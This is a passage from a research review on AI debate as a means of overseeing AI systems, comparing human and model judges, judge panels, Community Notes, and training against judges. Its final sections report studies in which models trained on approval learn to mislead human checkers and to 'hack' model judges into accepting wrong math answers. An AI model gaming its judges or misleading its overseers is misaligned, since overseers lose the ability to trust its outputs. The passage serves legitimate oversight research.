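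These annotators were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the competitive debaters when GPT-4 was debating. The figures give no sign that debating experience makes people better judges, but the two studies differ too much to rule it out. Khan and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument, while Michael and colleagues left out questions that one or two sentences from the story could settle.

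Khan and colleagues selected their judges by how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another, without checking whether the verdicts were correct. They did this because a developer who needs debate won't know the correct answers. Selecting for agreement is a reasonable way to remove careless judges, but it could also remove the only judge who notices a trick that fools the others.

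Letting the judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates. This is surprising because every judge in Irving and Askell's informal trial got the answer right once they could interrupt. Perhaps questions matter more when judges have misunderstood the problem, as in that trial, than when they are only missing facts. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of error in debates was again a weak case for the right answer, usually because the AI had chosen poor quotations.

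These debates worked in large part because the debaters could use verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. They tested this with an AI judge, which became less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote. It was most accurate when they could quote but not argue, so the arguments themselves helped the wrong side. Milgrom and Roberts also assumed that the judge could verify the facts when they reached their reassuring result for naive judges. But many questions that AI developers care about have no text to quote from.

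### Judges who already have an opinion

Few people have strong views about a story they haven't read, and the judges in the 2023 study nearly always started close to 50–50. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who did have strong views, using claims about COVID-19. The researchers screened 650 people online and selected 34 whose beliefs matched the scientific mainstream and 34 who were skeptical of it. The judges assessed true and false claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, citing scientific sources, and the judges could question it over three rounds.

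| Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64% | 71% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63% | 56% |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62% | 69% |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 59% | 64% |

Mainstream judges started with almost no advantage. People can evidently agree with scientists in general without knowing the subject. For example, someone who believes that masks work may not know how cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

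Rahman and colleagues found that debate helped mainstream and skeptical judges equally, improving both groups by 7 points. They emphasize that debate beat consultancy by 15 points for mainstream judges but by only 5 for skeptical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap comes from consultancy, which made the mainstream judges worse.

The damage was greatest when a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Mainstream judges then gave up the right answer in 60% of sessions, and skeptical judges in 39%. When the judge was wrong and the consultant right, the two groups changed their minds about equally often, 78% and 72% of the time. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities also trust an AI that cites journal articles. Each group had only 34 people, who each judged several claims, so the difference needs to be replicated. If it holds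 up, a developer who picked judges for their sensible general beliefs might choose the ones a single persuasive AI could most easily mislead. Mainstream judges were misled much less often when the AI had an opponent, going from right to wrong in only 9% of debates, compared with 23% of all consultancy sessions.

Judges also have little reason to defer to a consultant that is wrong half the time. Real models are usually right, so a judge who always agrees with them can do fairly well but will miss the errors that oversight is supposed to catch. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 192 people recruited online. Each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed alone, then talked to a language model that they knew was right most of the time. The model's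 own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

The participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have reached 75% by always accepting its answer. On the question where the model was wrong, only 72 of the 192 participants ended up right, and about 20 of those were lucky, because the model happened to argue for the right answer when they asked.

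Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, as in a very short debate. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit. The arguments made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer and helped when the model was wrong, but the participants who read them were worse at judging how confident to be. People who were better with numbers did slightly better on the main task, but scores on a test of whether people stop to check their intuitions didn't predict accuracy.

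Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people working with a language model did better than either alone. On factual questions, people who kept questioning the model did worse than those who asked once or not at all. The combination probably did better because participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. If so, the advantage came from their knowledge of the subject rather than skill at questioning, and it shrinks as models become able to answer nearly everything their judges can. In a second experiment, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

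### Manipulated debates about detective stories

Unlike the experimenters above, Liu and colleagues deliberately changed how one side presented its case in an October 2026 study of detective debates. This report used the study's two-sided design earlier to define the presentation effect. In each of four mysteries, two AI debaters accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. Each mystery had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, 68 debates in all. The manipulations were logical fallacies, jargon, extra length and anchoring, which meant building later arguments around facts already stated in the opening. Each side used each manipulation equally often. The debaters couldn't invent facts.

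The analysis covered 369 people recruited online who judged one debate each. They had a practice round with feedback and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the real culprit. They never saw the original story and couldn't ask questions.

| Debates | People | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side manipulated | 72 | 71% |
| First speaker manipulated | 148 | 67% |
| Second speaker manipulated | 149 | 50% |

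The shift toward the manipulated side is 8.6 points, half the gap between the last two rows, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2, so the manipulations very probably worked. It is less clear that they helped both speakers. The statistical model assumes they did, which would put the plain debates at about 61%. The observed 71% would suggest that manipulation helped only the second speaker, but 72 people are too few to tell.

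Jargon alone shifted verdicts by about 7 points, with an interval from −4 to 18, so it may have had no effect or one twice as large. The estimated shifts for the other manipulations were 7 points for fallacies, 9 for anchoring and 11 for extra length. None of the four effects was significant by itself, because only about 75 people saw each manipulation, and there was no evidence that one worked better than another. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that jargon sways debate judges, although the jargon estimate fits earlier laboratory findings on lay people.

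The judges' accuracy is at least as worrying as the shift. Across all the debates, 190 of the 369 participants (just over 51%) picked the real culprit. The truth therefore had an advantage of about 3 points, which is smaller than the effect of presentation. Judges did no better in the plain debates, so the manipulations don't explain the low accuracy.

However, the researchers had made the task hard by choosing as the wrong answer the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had most often thought guilty. Among the people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% for the story about a missing briefcase to 72% for the one about a missing quarterback. With only four stories, the overall figure of 51% reflects these particular puzzles more than the ability of lay judges.

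The small number of stories also makes another result hard to interpret. Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the first two may just have been easier. The AI judges that the researchers used for screening didn't find them easier, which slightly favors the order explanation. Swapping the speaking order within each story would show which explanation is right.

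### Experience and awareness

Liu and colleagues asked participants about their experience of judging debates and taking part in them, and how familiar they were with detective stories and with the kind of manipulation they had seen. Accuracy did not rise with any of these. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who said they didn't, though this difference was barely significant and one of many comparisons. Knowing a bias by name didn't help people resist it either. Each extra point of familiarity left the odds of siding with the manipulated debater unchanged, within about 14% either way.

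Recognizing the manipulation in a debate may be more useful than knowing about it in general, but few people recognized it. When asked after their verdict, 55% said they had noticed biased behavior in a manipulated debate, compared with 49% in a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side. These people had chosen that side 48% of the time, while everyone else had chosen it 63% of the time.

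This might mean that spotting a trick protects a judge, but the question came after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be quicker to call it biased. The judges who named the right side were also no better at finding the culprit (52% correct, compared with 51%). A better test would warn a random half of the judges about the manipulation before they decide, roughly as an opponent in a debate could.

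Confidence was no guide to accuracy either, as the most confident participants were right less than half the time. It was a much better guide in the story experiments. Khan and colleagues found that verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were 94% accurate. Those judges had weeks of practice, while the detective judges had one practice round, so training may have taught the story judges when to be unsure. The quotations may also have given them better reasons to be confident.

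Participants' written explanations suggest that relying on physical evidence sometimes helps. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in a thick carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 people who relied mainly on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with only two of the 13 who relied on who had the opportunity. Many of those 13 focused on the pockets. But physical evidence didn't help in the story about the missing quarterback, and across the stories, people who relied on it sided with the manipulated debater about as often as anyone else. Relying on physical evidence is good advice when a mystery has a decisive physical clue and the judge knows it does.

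The experiment is weaker evidence about real expertise than these results suggest. Participants rated their own experience, and someone who debated at school for a term may have rated it as highly as a regular tournament judge would. An online sample of the general public probably included few people with extensive debating experience. Nobody could be a subject expert in the usual sense, because the facts of the case existed only in a story the judges hadn't read. We therefore can't conclude that an experienced debate judge would do no better.

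The size of the shift also depends on screening. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it. Unscreened jargon might have had a smaller effect. But an AI in training practices extensively against its judge, so it could find manipulations that work better than any of these.

### Stronger arguers, and the comparison nobody made

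The arguers in the older experiments were weak by current standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with lay people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, AI was more persuasive than the human experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practiced for hours and could win £1,000. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

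The human debaters whose judges had an 84% success rate in 2023 were mostly undergraduates, so AI can probably now argue more persuasively than they did. However, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the persuaders, not the judges, and they measured persuasion rather than whether people ended up with true beliefs. Their experiments also resemble consultancy more than debate, because no opponent answered the AI.

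When both debaters become more persuasive, the honest one may gain more. Khan and colleagues found that as arguers became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. In the logistic model, the debate result would mean that better arguing raised a, the truth advantage, by more than it raised the dishonest side's lead in irrelevant features. But they made the arguers more persuasive by choosing among drafts, and months of training on verdicts might produce winning tactics that none of the drafts contained.

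Much of AI's advantage over people seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Developers can impose such limits easily, and Khan and colleagues already held each debater to 150 words a turn. But a limit could also hurt the honest side, as it did when OpenAI's debaters had to explain displacement in 250 characters.

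None of these studies randomly assigned subject experts, experienced debate judges and lay people to the same AI debates. The competitive debaters, the trained annotators and the online participants judged different debates under different rules, so we can't tell from their scores which kind of judge is hardest to fool. Rahman's mainstream and skeptical judges judged the same kind of debate, but they differed in belief rather than expertise.

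Researchers could make the missing comparison by recruiting virologists, tournament judges and lay people, and showing all three groups the same debates, half about virology and half about an unrelated science. Within each group, they could use the same two-sided design as the detective study. If virologists resisted jargon only in the virology debates, the likely reason would be their knowledge of the subject, whereas resistance in both kinds of debate would more likely come from something else about them.

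The experiment would have to be large. The detective study used 369 verdicts and measured its shift to within about 6 points either way. Two groups of that size would be enough to reliably detect a difference between their presentation effects only if it were about 11 points or more, which is larger than the whole effect. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 1,900 verdicts per group. If each person judged 20 debates, that would require about 95 virologists, and more if each virologist tended to repeat the same mistake.

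## Panels of judges: size, diversity and voting

A developer who can't find one judge who is hard to fool could take a majority vote of several. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote among many people can be very accurate even if the individual voters are mediocre. His theorem requires that each judge be right more than half the time and that one judge's mistakes not depend on another's. A persuasive falsehood can break the first condition, and judges who have a lot in common break the second.

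### Why majorities help, and when they hurt

Suppose each judge is right with probability p, whatever the others decide. Three judges reach the right verdict if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). At p = 60% these add up to 65%. For any odd number of judges n,

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j above n/2

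where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick which j judges are right.

To see why size helps, add two judges to a panel of 2m + 1. They can change the verdict only if the panel was split by a single vote and both of them join the losing side. Sometimes this rescues a wrong verdict and sometimes it spoils a right one. The net change in accuracy is

C(2m + 1, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ · (2p − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, so two more judges help whenever p is above one half and hurt whenever it is below.

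| Judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 7 | 71% | 39% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

A panel's average accuracy can hide questions on which its judges are more often wrong than right. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time on half the questions, but only 45% of the time on the other half, where the wrong side can argue for an attractive falsehood. Their average accuracy is 60%, but a majority vote of seven raises it only to 66%, because voting raises the 75% to 93% and lowers the 45% to 39%. Trained debaters would seek out the questions with attractive falsehoods, as they would any systematic error, and a bigger panel would get those questions wrong more often.

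### Judges who make the same mistakes

The correlation φ between two judges' errors is 0 if knowing that one is wrong tells you nothing about the other, and 1 if they always err together. Averaging k independent votes divides the random variation by k. If each pair of judges has correlation φ, the variation falls only to (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k of what it was, so the k votes are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

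independent ones. However large the panel gets, this number stays below 1/φ.

| Correlation between errors | Value of 3 votes | Value of 9 votes | Value of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The bottom row is realistic for a panel of one language model answering several times. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited such panels on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which the worse answer often looks better. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

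If that model's errors had been independent, five votes would have lowered its accuracy to 43%, because it started below 50%. High correlation removes both the benefit and the harm of voting. Yang and colleagues predicted the panels' accuracy to within about a point by assuming that each question has its own probability of a correct vote. When that probability is close to 0 or 1 for most questions, asking again usually gives the same answer.

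Panels that mixed different models in the audit also fell short of what independent voting would achieve. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the shortfall for nine models from seven companies. Most of the questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time.

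Models from the same company made errors that were barely more alike than those of models from different companies, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more correlated. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, though independent errors would almost never have produced a unanimous mistake.

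Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on these questions, about twice as many as the models. But an answer counted as right if it matched the choice of most of the 100 people who had labeled the question. An error shared by most of them would therefore count as right, so the comparison favors human panels. It also slightly favors the best single model, because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know which model was best.

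Newer models and a different design don't seem to stop judges from making the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident mistakes across seven sets of graded work, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Panels that pooled the judges' verdicts were not reliably better than the best single judge. Some of these mistakes may have come from conventions that the human graders followed but nobody had written down for the models, so the true overlap in errors could be smaller.

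A developer should draw less confidence from agreement between judges who tend to make the same errors. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time, and before hearing any verdicts we think a claim is as likely to be true as false. If three independent judges accept the claim, it is 98% likely to be true. If the three always vote alike, it is only 80% likely. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, worry about mistaking correlated results for independent ones on a larger scale. AI systems that share weights, data and training may produce safety research whose errors are more correlated than those of human researchers. Somebody who combines the results as if they were independent could then conclude that a dangerous system is safe, even if no single result is wrong.

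### Human judges, alone and together

Carro and colleagues, who staged the debates about supersonic airliners and nine other technologies, ran the most direct test of panels in AI debate. They recruited non-experts in these subjects online and analyzed 507 of their judgments. Each participant first chose between two general claims, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs in each condition. Participants then answered a specific question, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again.

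Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. In each role, its arguments had to be consistent with the general claim behind its answer, which stopped both debaters from gradually arguing for the truth in different words. In two of the conditions in the next table, people discussed the debate afterwards.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
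|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Debate moved 21% of single judges from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% the other way. With consultancy, nearly equal shares moved in each direction, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The contrast is encouraging for debate, but the debate group happened to start ten points lower in accuracy and so had more room to improve. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of 92 and 80 people.

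Another group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology, to test whether the correction would carry over. Their accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues simulated voting by putting people from the single-judge and discussion conditions who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three. They worked out how each group would have voted from the answers its members gave after the debate but before any discussion. This is a reasonable way to study voting without communication, since the voters wouldn't have interacted anyway, but it assumes that people would judge just as carefully if they knew that two others were voting too.

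The rise of almost 20 points overstates what voting contributed. Individuals in the conditions that supplied the groups were right about 59% of the time after the debate. The jury theorem predicts that three independent judges this accurate would reach 63%, and the groups reached 62.5%. Voting therefore seems to have added about four points, with the rest coming from the debate. Before the debate, individuals in these conditions were right slightly less than half the time. The groups did even worse, which made the later improvement look larger. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right verdict in 47 groups instead of 45, too small a difference to recommend it.

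Some independent evidence suggests that weighting votes by confidence could work. After a debate, 74% of the verdicts that people gave with at least 75% confidence were right, compared with 61% of all verdicts in the same sample. But persuasive arguers also try to make judges confident, and consultancy produced a lot of confidence without any gain in accuracy.

A group's starting beliefs mattered more than its voting rule. Under simple majority voting, debate raised the accuracy of groups in which most members held the true general belief from 67% to 83%. It raised the accuracy of groups with a mistaken majority from 19% to 42%, so they still usually chose the wrong answer. If most of a judging population shares a false belief, a panel drawn from it at random will usually have a mistaken majority.

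Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy over the debate alone. Groups of two to four people typed in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator to keep everyone involved. About 5% of participants switched to the right answer and about 6% switched away from it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Unlike court records, these data show whether discussion led people to the right answer, but a ten-minute online chat is a poor approximation of a jury that argues for days.

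In the rooms with AI, one person talked with two models instructed to defend opposite answers. The human judges' small improvement there was not significant. This setup is close to a second debate, so it isn't surprising that it added little to the first.

The study has weaknesses that apply to all these results. The researchers wrote the true and false statements and did not have experts in the ten subjects check them. The questions were unfamiliar but simple, whereas the work that developers most need help with involves long chains of reasoning. The debaters also had no chance to learn from earlier verdicts.

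### Panels of models

The same debates were much less useful to model judges. Many of these judges could already answer the questions correctly without the debates, so they had little room to improve. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. After reading a debate, Gemma was right 68% of the time if the correct side's argument came first and 27% if it came second.

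Carro and colleagues created judges who started out wrong by writing false general beliefs into the models' instructions, and gave other judges true ones. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further toward whatever it had been told to believe. Judges with a true belief went from 91% to 93% right, and judges with a false one from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 4% to 20%. The judges were told to answer from an assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some of their resistance to changing their answers may therefore have come from following instructions, so they are an imperfect stand-in for models that are sincerely mistaken.

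The researchers then formed panels of three and seven judges in which the majority, by a margin of one, held either the true or the false belief. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels used five models, and each judge also had an invented identity, including a religion and a political party.

| Panel | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 50.5% | 50.0% |
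| 7 copies of one model | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 diverse judges | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 diverse judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to the final accuracy of any kind of panel, including those that voted. Diverse panels of seven gained nine points more from discussion than panels of seven identical judges. But the diverse panels included different models as well as different identities, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. They were also more accurate before the debate started, perhaps because some of their members were better at resisting the false belief.

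This finding is compatible with Kohli's, although one seems to support mixing models and the other seems to count against it. Kohli's models made similar mistakes on their own. In Carro's experiment, the researchers gave the misled judges their mistake, and some models held on to it less firmly than others. A mixed panel may be good at correcting an error that only some of its members have, but no help with one that comes from training data they all share. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in diverse panels, so their experiment doesn't show whether mixing would help judges who never talk to each other.

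In the discussions, judges often just followed the majority. In panels of three copies of the same judge, a judge who disagreed with the other two after the debate switched sides 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Most of the loss came from panels with a well-informed majority, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

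Carro and colleagues also suggest that false views were more persuasive than true ones in panels of copies. Lone judges with a true belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted it 18% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, and with seven judges the difference between diverse and uniform panels was too large to attribute to chance. A developer who wants several models to judge a debate would probably do better to collect their votes separately than to have copies of one model reach agreement.

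### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Human crowds are easier to make diverse. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared a crowd with professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article. The crowd was 1,128 Americans recruited online, who each read only the headline and opening sentences of 20 articles. A crowd's rating cost about 90 cents per story, according to MIT News.

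All three professionals put an article in the same category, such as true or misleading, only 49% of the time, and the average correlation between two professionals' accuracy ratings was 0.62. The average rating from a politically balanced group of eight lay people who could see the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the average of the three professionals, which was not significantly different from 0.62. With 22 lay people, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher.

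This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three professionals' ratings contains less noise than one professional's rating and so is easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agree with one another, the fourth's ratings would correlate with their average at about 0.72. So even though they had read only two or three sentences, 22 lay people came close to a professional who had researched the story, but probably didn't surpass one.

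The lay crowd did best on articles that the professionals agreed on. Given one article that most of the three professionals called true and another that most did not, a crowd of 26 lay people who could see the publishers rated the first higher 86% of the time. They did so at least 90% of the time for articles on which all three professionals agreed, and between 74% and 78% of the time for the others. Disagreement among experts therefore suggests that a lay crowd may struggle too.

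Political balance kept either party's supporters from dominating the ratings, but some raters were still better at the task than others. People who knew more about politics, stopped to check their intuitions or preferred the Democratic Party agreed more with the fact-checkers. Selecting only these people might have raised the crowd's score, but it would have removed the diversity that made the crowd's verdict hard to dismiss as partisan. It would also have relied on the fact-checkers themselves being unbiased.

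Lay people may be less useful on scientific subjects. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites research in which crowds' credibility ratings were closer to journalism experts' ratings than to science experts'. Anyone who follows the news may notice that a headline about a politician's arrest sounds wrong, but few people know enough to judge a claim about vaccine chemistry. The crowds had no debate to read, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well lay people can learn a technical subject from two debaters.

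### Requiring agreement across a divide

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, requires agreement across a diverse panel. Users write notes that correct or explain misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Under a simple majority rule, the larger political camp could publish any note it liked.

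The algorithm predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the formula

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

where μ is a baseline for all ratings and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a line that captures the main disagreement among raters, which the algorithm works out from the ratings without asking anyone about politics. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. What remains is iₙ, the helpfulness that neither generosity nor shared opinions can explain. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains that a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several other checks.

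Suppose 90 left-leaning users find a note helpful and ten right-leaning users do not, while 40 out of 50 users on each side find a second note helpful. The second note is much more likely to appear, despite having 80% approval to the first note's 90%, because the algorithm can attribute most of the first note's approval to politics.

Notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines, the subject that researchers have checked most closely. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about the vaccines to be accurate. Lay judgment doesn't deserve all the credit, because note writers often rely on professional fact-checks, as *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) points out. Notes also tend to cover claims that are easy to check, according to research cited in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community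 Notes* (2026).

Because of this caution, X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. That is quicker than professional fact-checkers, who took a median of four days to respond to false stories during the 2022 US midterm elections. But earlier research found that a post had typically received about 80% of its attention by the time a note became visible. Meta tested a similar system, which published 6% of proposed notes, and decided not to extend it to more countries because it judged the system too slow and too easy to manipulate.

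Part of the delay comes from how the algorithm treats small numbers of ratings. Let r̄ be the average amount by which a note's k ratings exceed what the raters' generosity and opinions predict. Then

iₙ = r̄ · k / (k + 9)

approximately, as if every note began with nine ratings of zero. To reach 0.40, a note with ten ratings needs an r̄ of 0.76, while one with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. This protects against a few enthusiastic friends of the author, but many good notes stop attracting ratings before they qualify. A mildly favorable rating can even count against a note, because it raises k without adding enough to the total.

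Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. Applied to 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published three quarters of the notes that X chose and about 36,000 others. The notes chosen by both would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Raters sampled from the wider population liked the additional notes about as much as those that only X had published, but nobody checked whether the additional notes were true.

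An arguer could exploit the requirement for agreement. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes they targeted from appearing. Raters can also pretend to belong to one camp and then supply the cross-party agreement that a bad note needs. Allen's crowd would be harder to infiltrate because the researchers decided who rated which article, and a developer who hires judges could do the same.

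Even with honest raters, the formula corrects only for the disagreement it can measure. A note that flatters the left will lose points from raters on the right, but an error that both sides find convincing will score as well as a true note. An AI debate could similarly require approval from both subject experts and lay judges, which should stop tricks that work on only one group. It would also block true claims that only the experts could follow.

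X has allowed AI systems to write Community Notes since July 2025, but people still rate them, so the system is now close to an oversight game. A model trained on those ratings could learn to write accurate, well-sourced notes, or it could learn to use a confident tone that persuades left and right equally, and the published formula has no term to account for tone.

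## Language models as judges, and what training against a judge teaches

A model trained against a judge can learn which arguments the judge accepts without learning why they work, because it trains on thousands of verdicts. Even in the smallest experiment below, each model received at least 9,600 verdicts from one judge. Debaters who face a stable pool of judges learn its preferences in a similar way, but from far fewer decisions, and their judges can grow tired of a tactic. In training, the judge is usually another language model that is not updated, so its weaknesses remain throughout.

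A judge can make many mistakes and still be useful for training, because training compares a model's attempts at the same question with one another. If a harsh judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get more reward on average. If a judge accepts 95% of both, training doesn't favor correct solutions, so the model will learn whatever gets the remaining 5% accepted. Judge hacking can cause a judge that once favored correct solutions to accept nearly all solutions, whether correct or wrong.

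### Training on human approval

The best-known evidence that this can happen with human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long stories or write short programs, then asked people to check the models' work from before and after training. The 35 people who checked story answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer, too little time to read the story. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program and could run tests on it.

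| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, model of readers' verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, model of general preferences between chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The students who checked programs had relevant training, but they too approved more wrong answers afterwards. No lay people checked the same programs, so we can't tell how much the students' knowledge reduced their errors.

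People didn't give the verdicts during training. For the programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot had found that human checkers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people, while actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. A model could therefore learn to write programs that people accept, even though no person judged its programs during training.

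The story results now look less typical of ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories very short. In 86% to 88% of examples, the model answering the question couldn't have found the answer in the text it received. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could judge an answer only by how convincing it sounded.

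Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model showed no sign of earning more reward while becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little but still didn't show the original pattern, so the missing text may not fully explain that pattern. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. They accept that training on approval can encourage models to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often that happens. People did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, but those models might have learned something better from a judge who could see the evidence.

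### Judges of several sizes

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but no answer key, and judged whether the final answer was correct. Wang then tested the trained models on 200 problems not used in training. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which solved 33% of these problems before training.

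| Judge family and size | Answers accepted before | Answers accepted after | Answers correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 59% | 94% | 21% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 60% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% | 58% | 33% |

Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points at any stage of training. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. For example, the largest Qwen judge accepted a solution that gave the total of 5, 8 and 28 pictures as 31 instead of 41.

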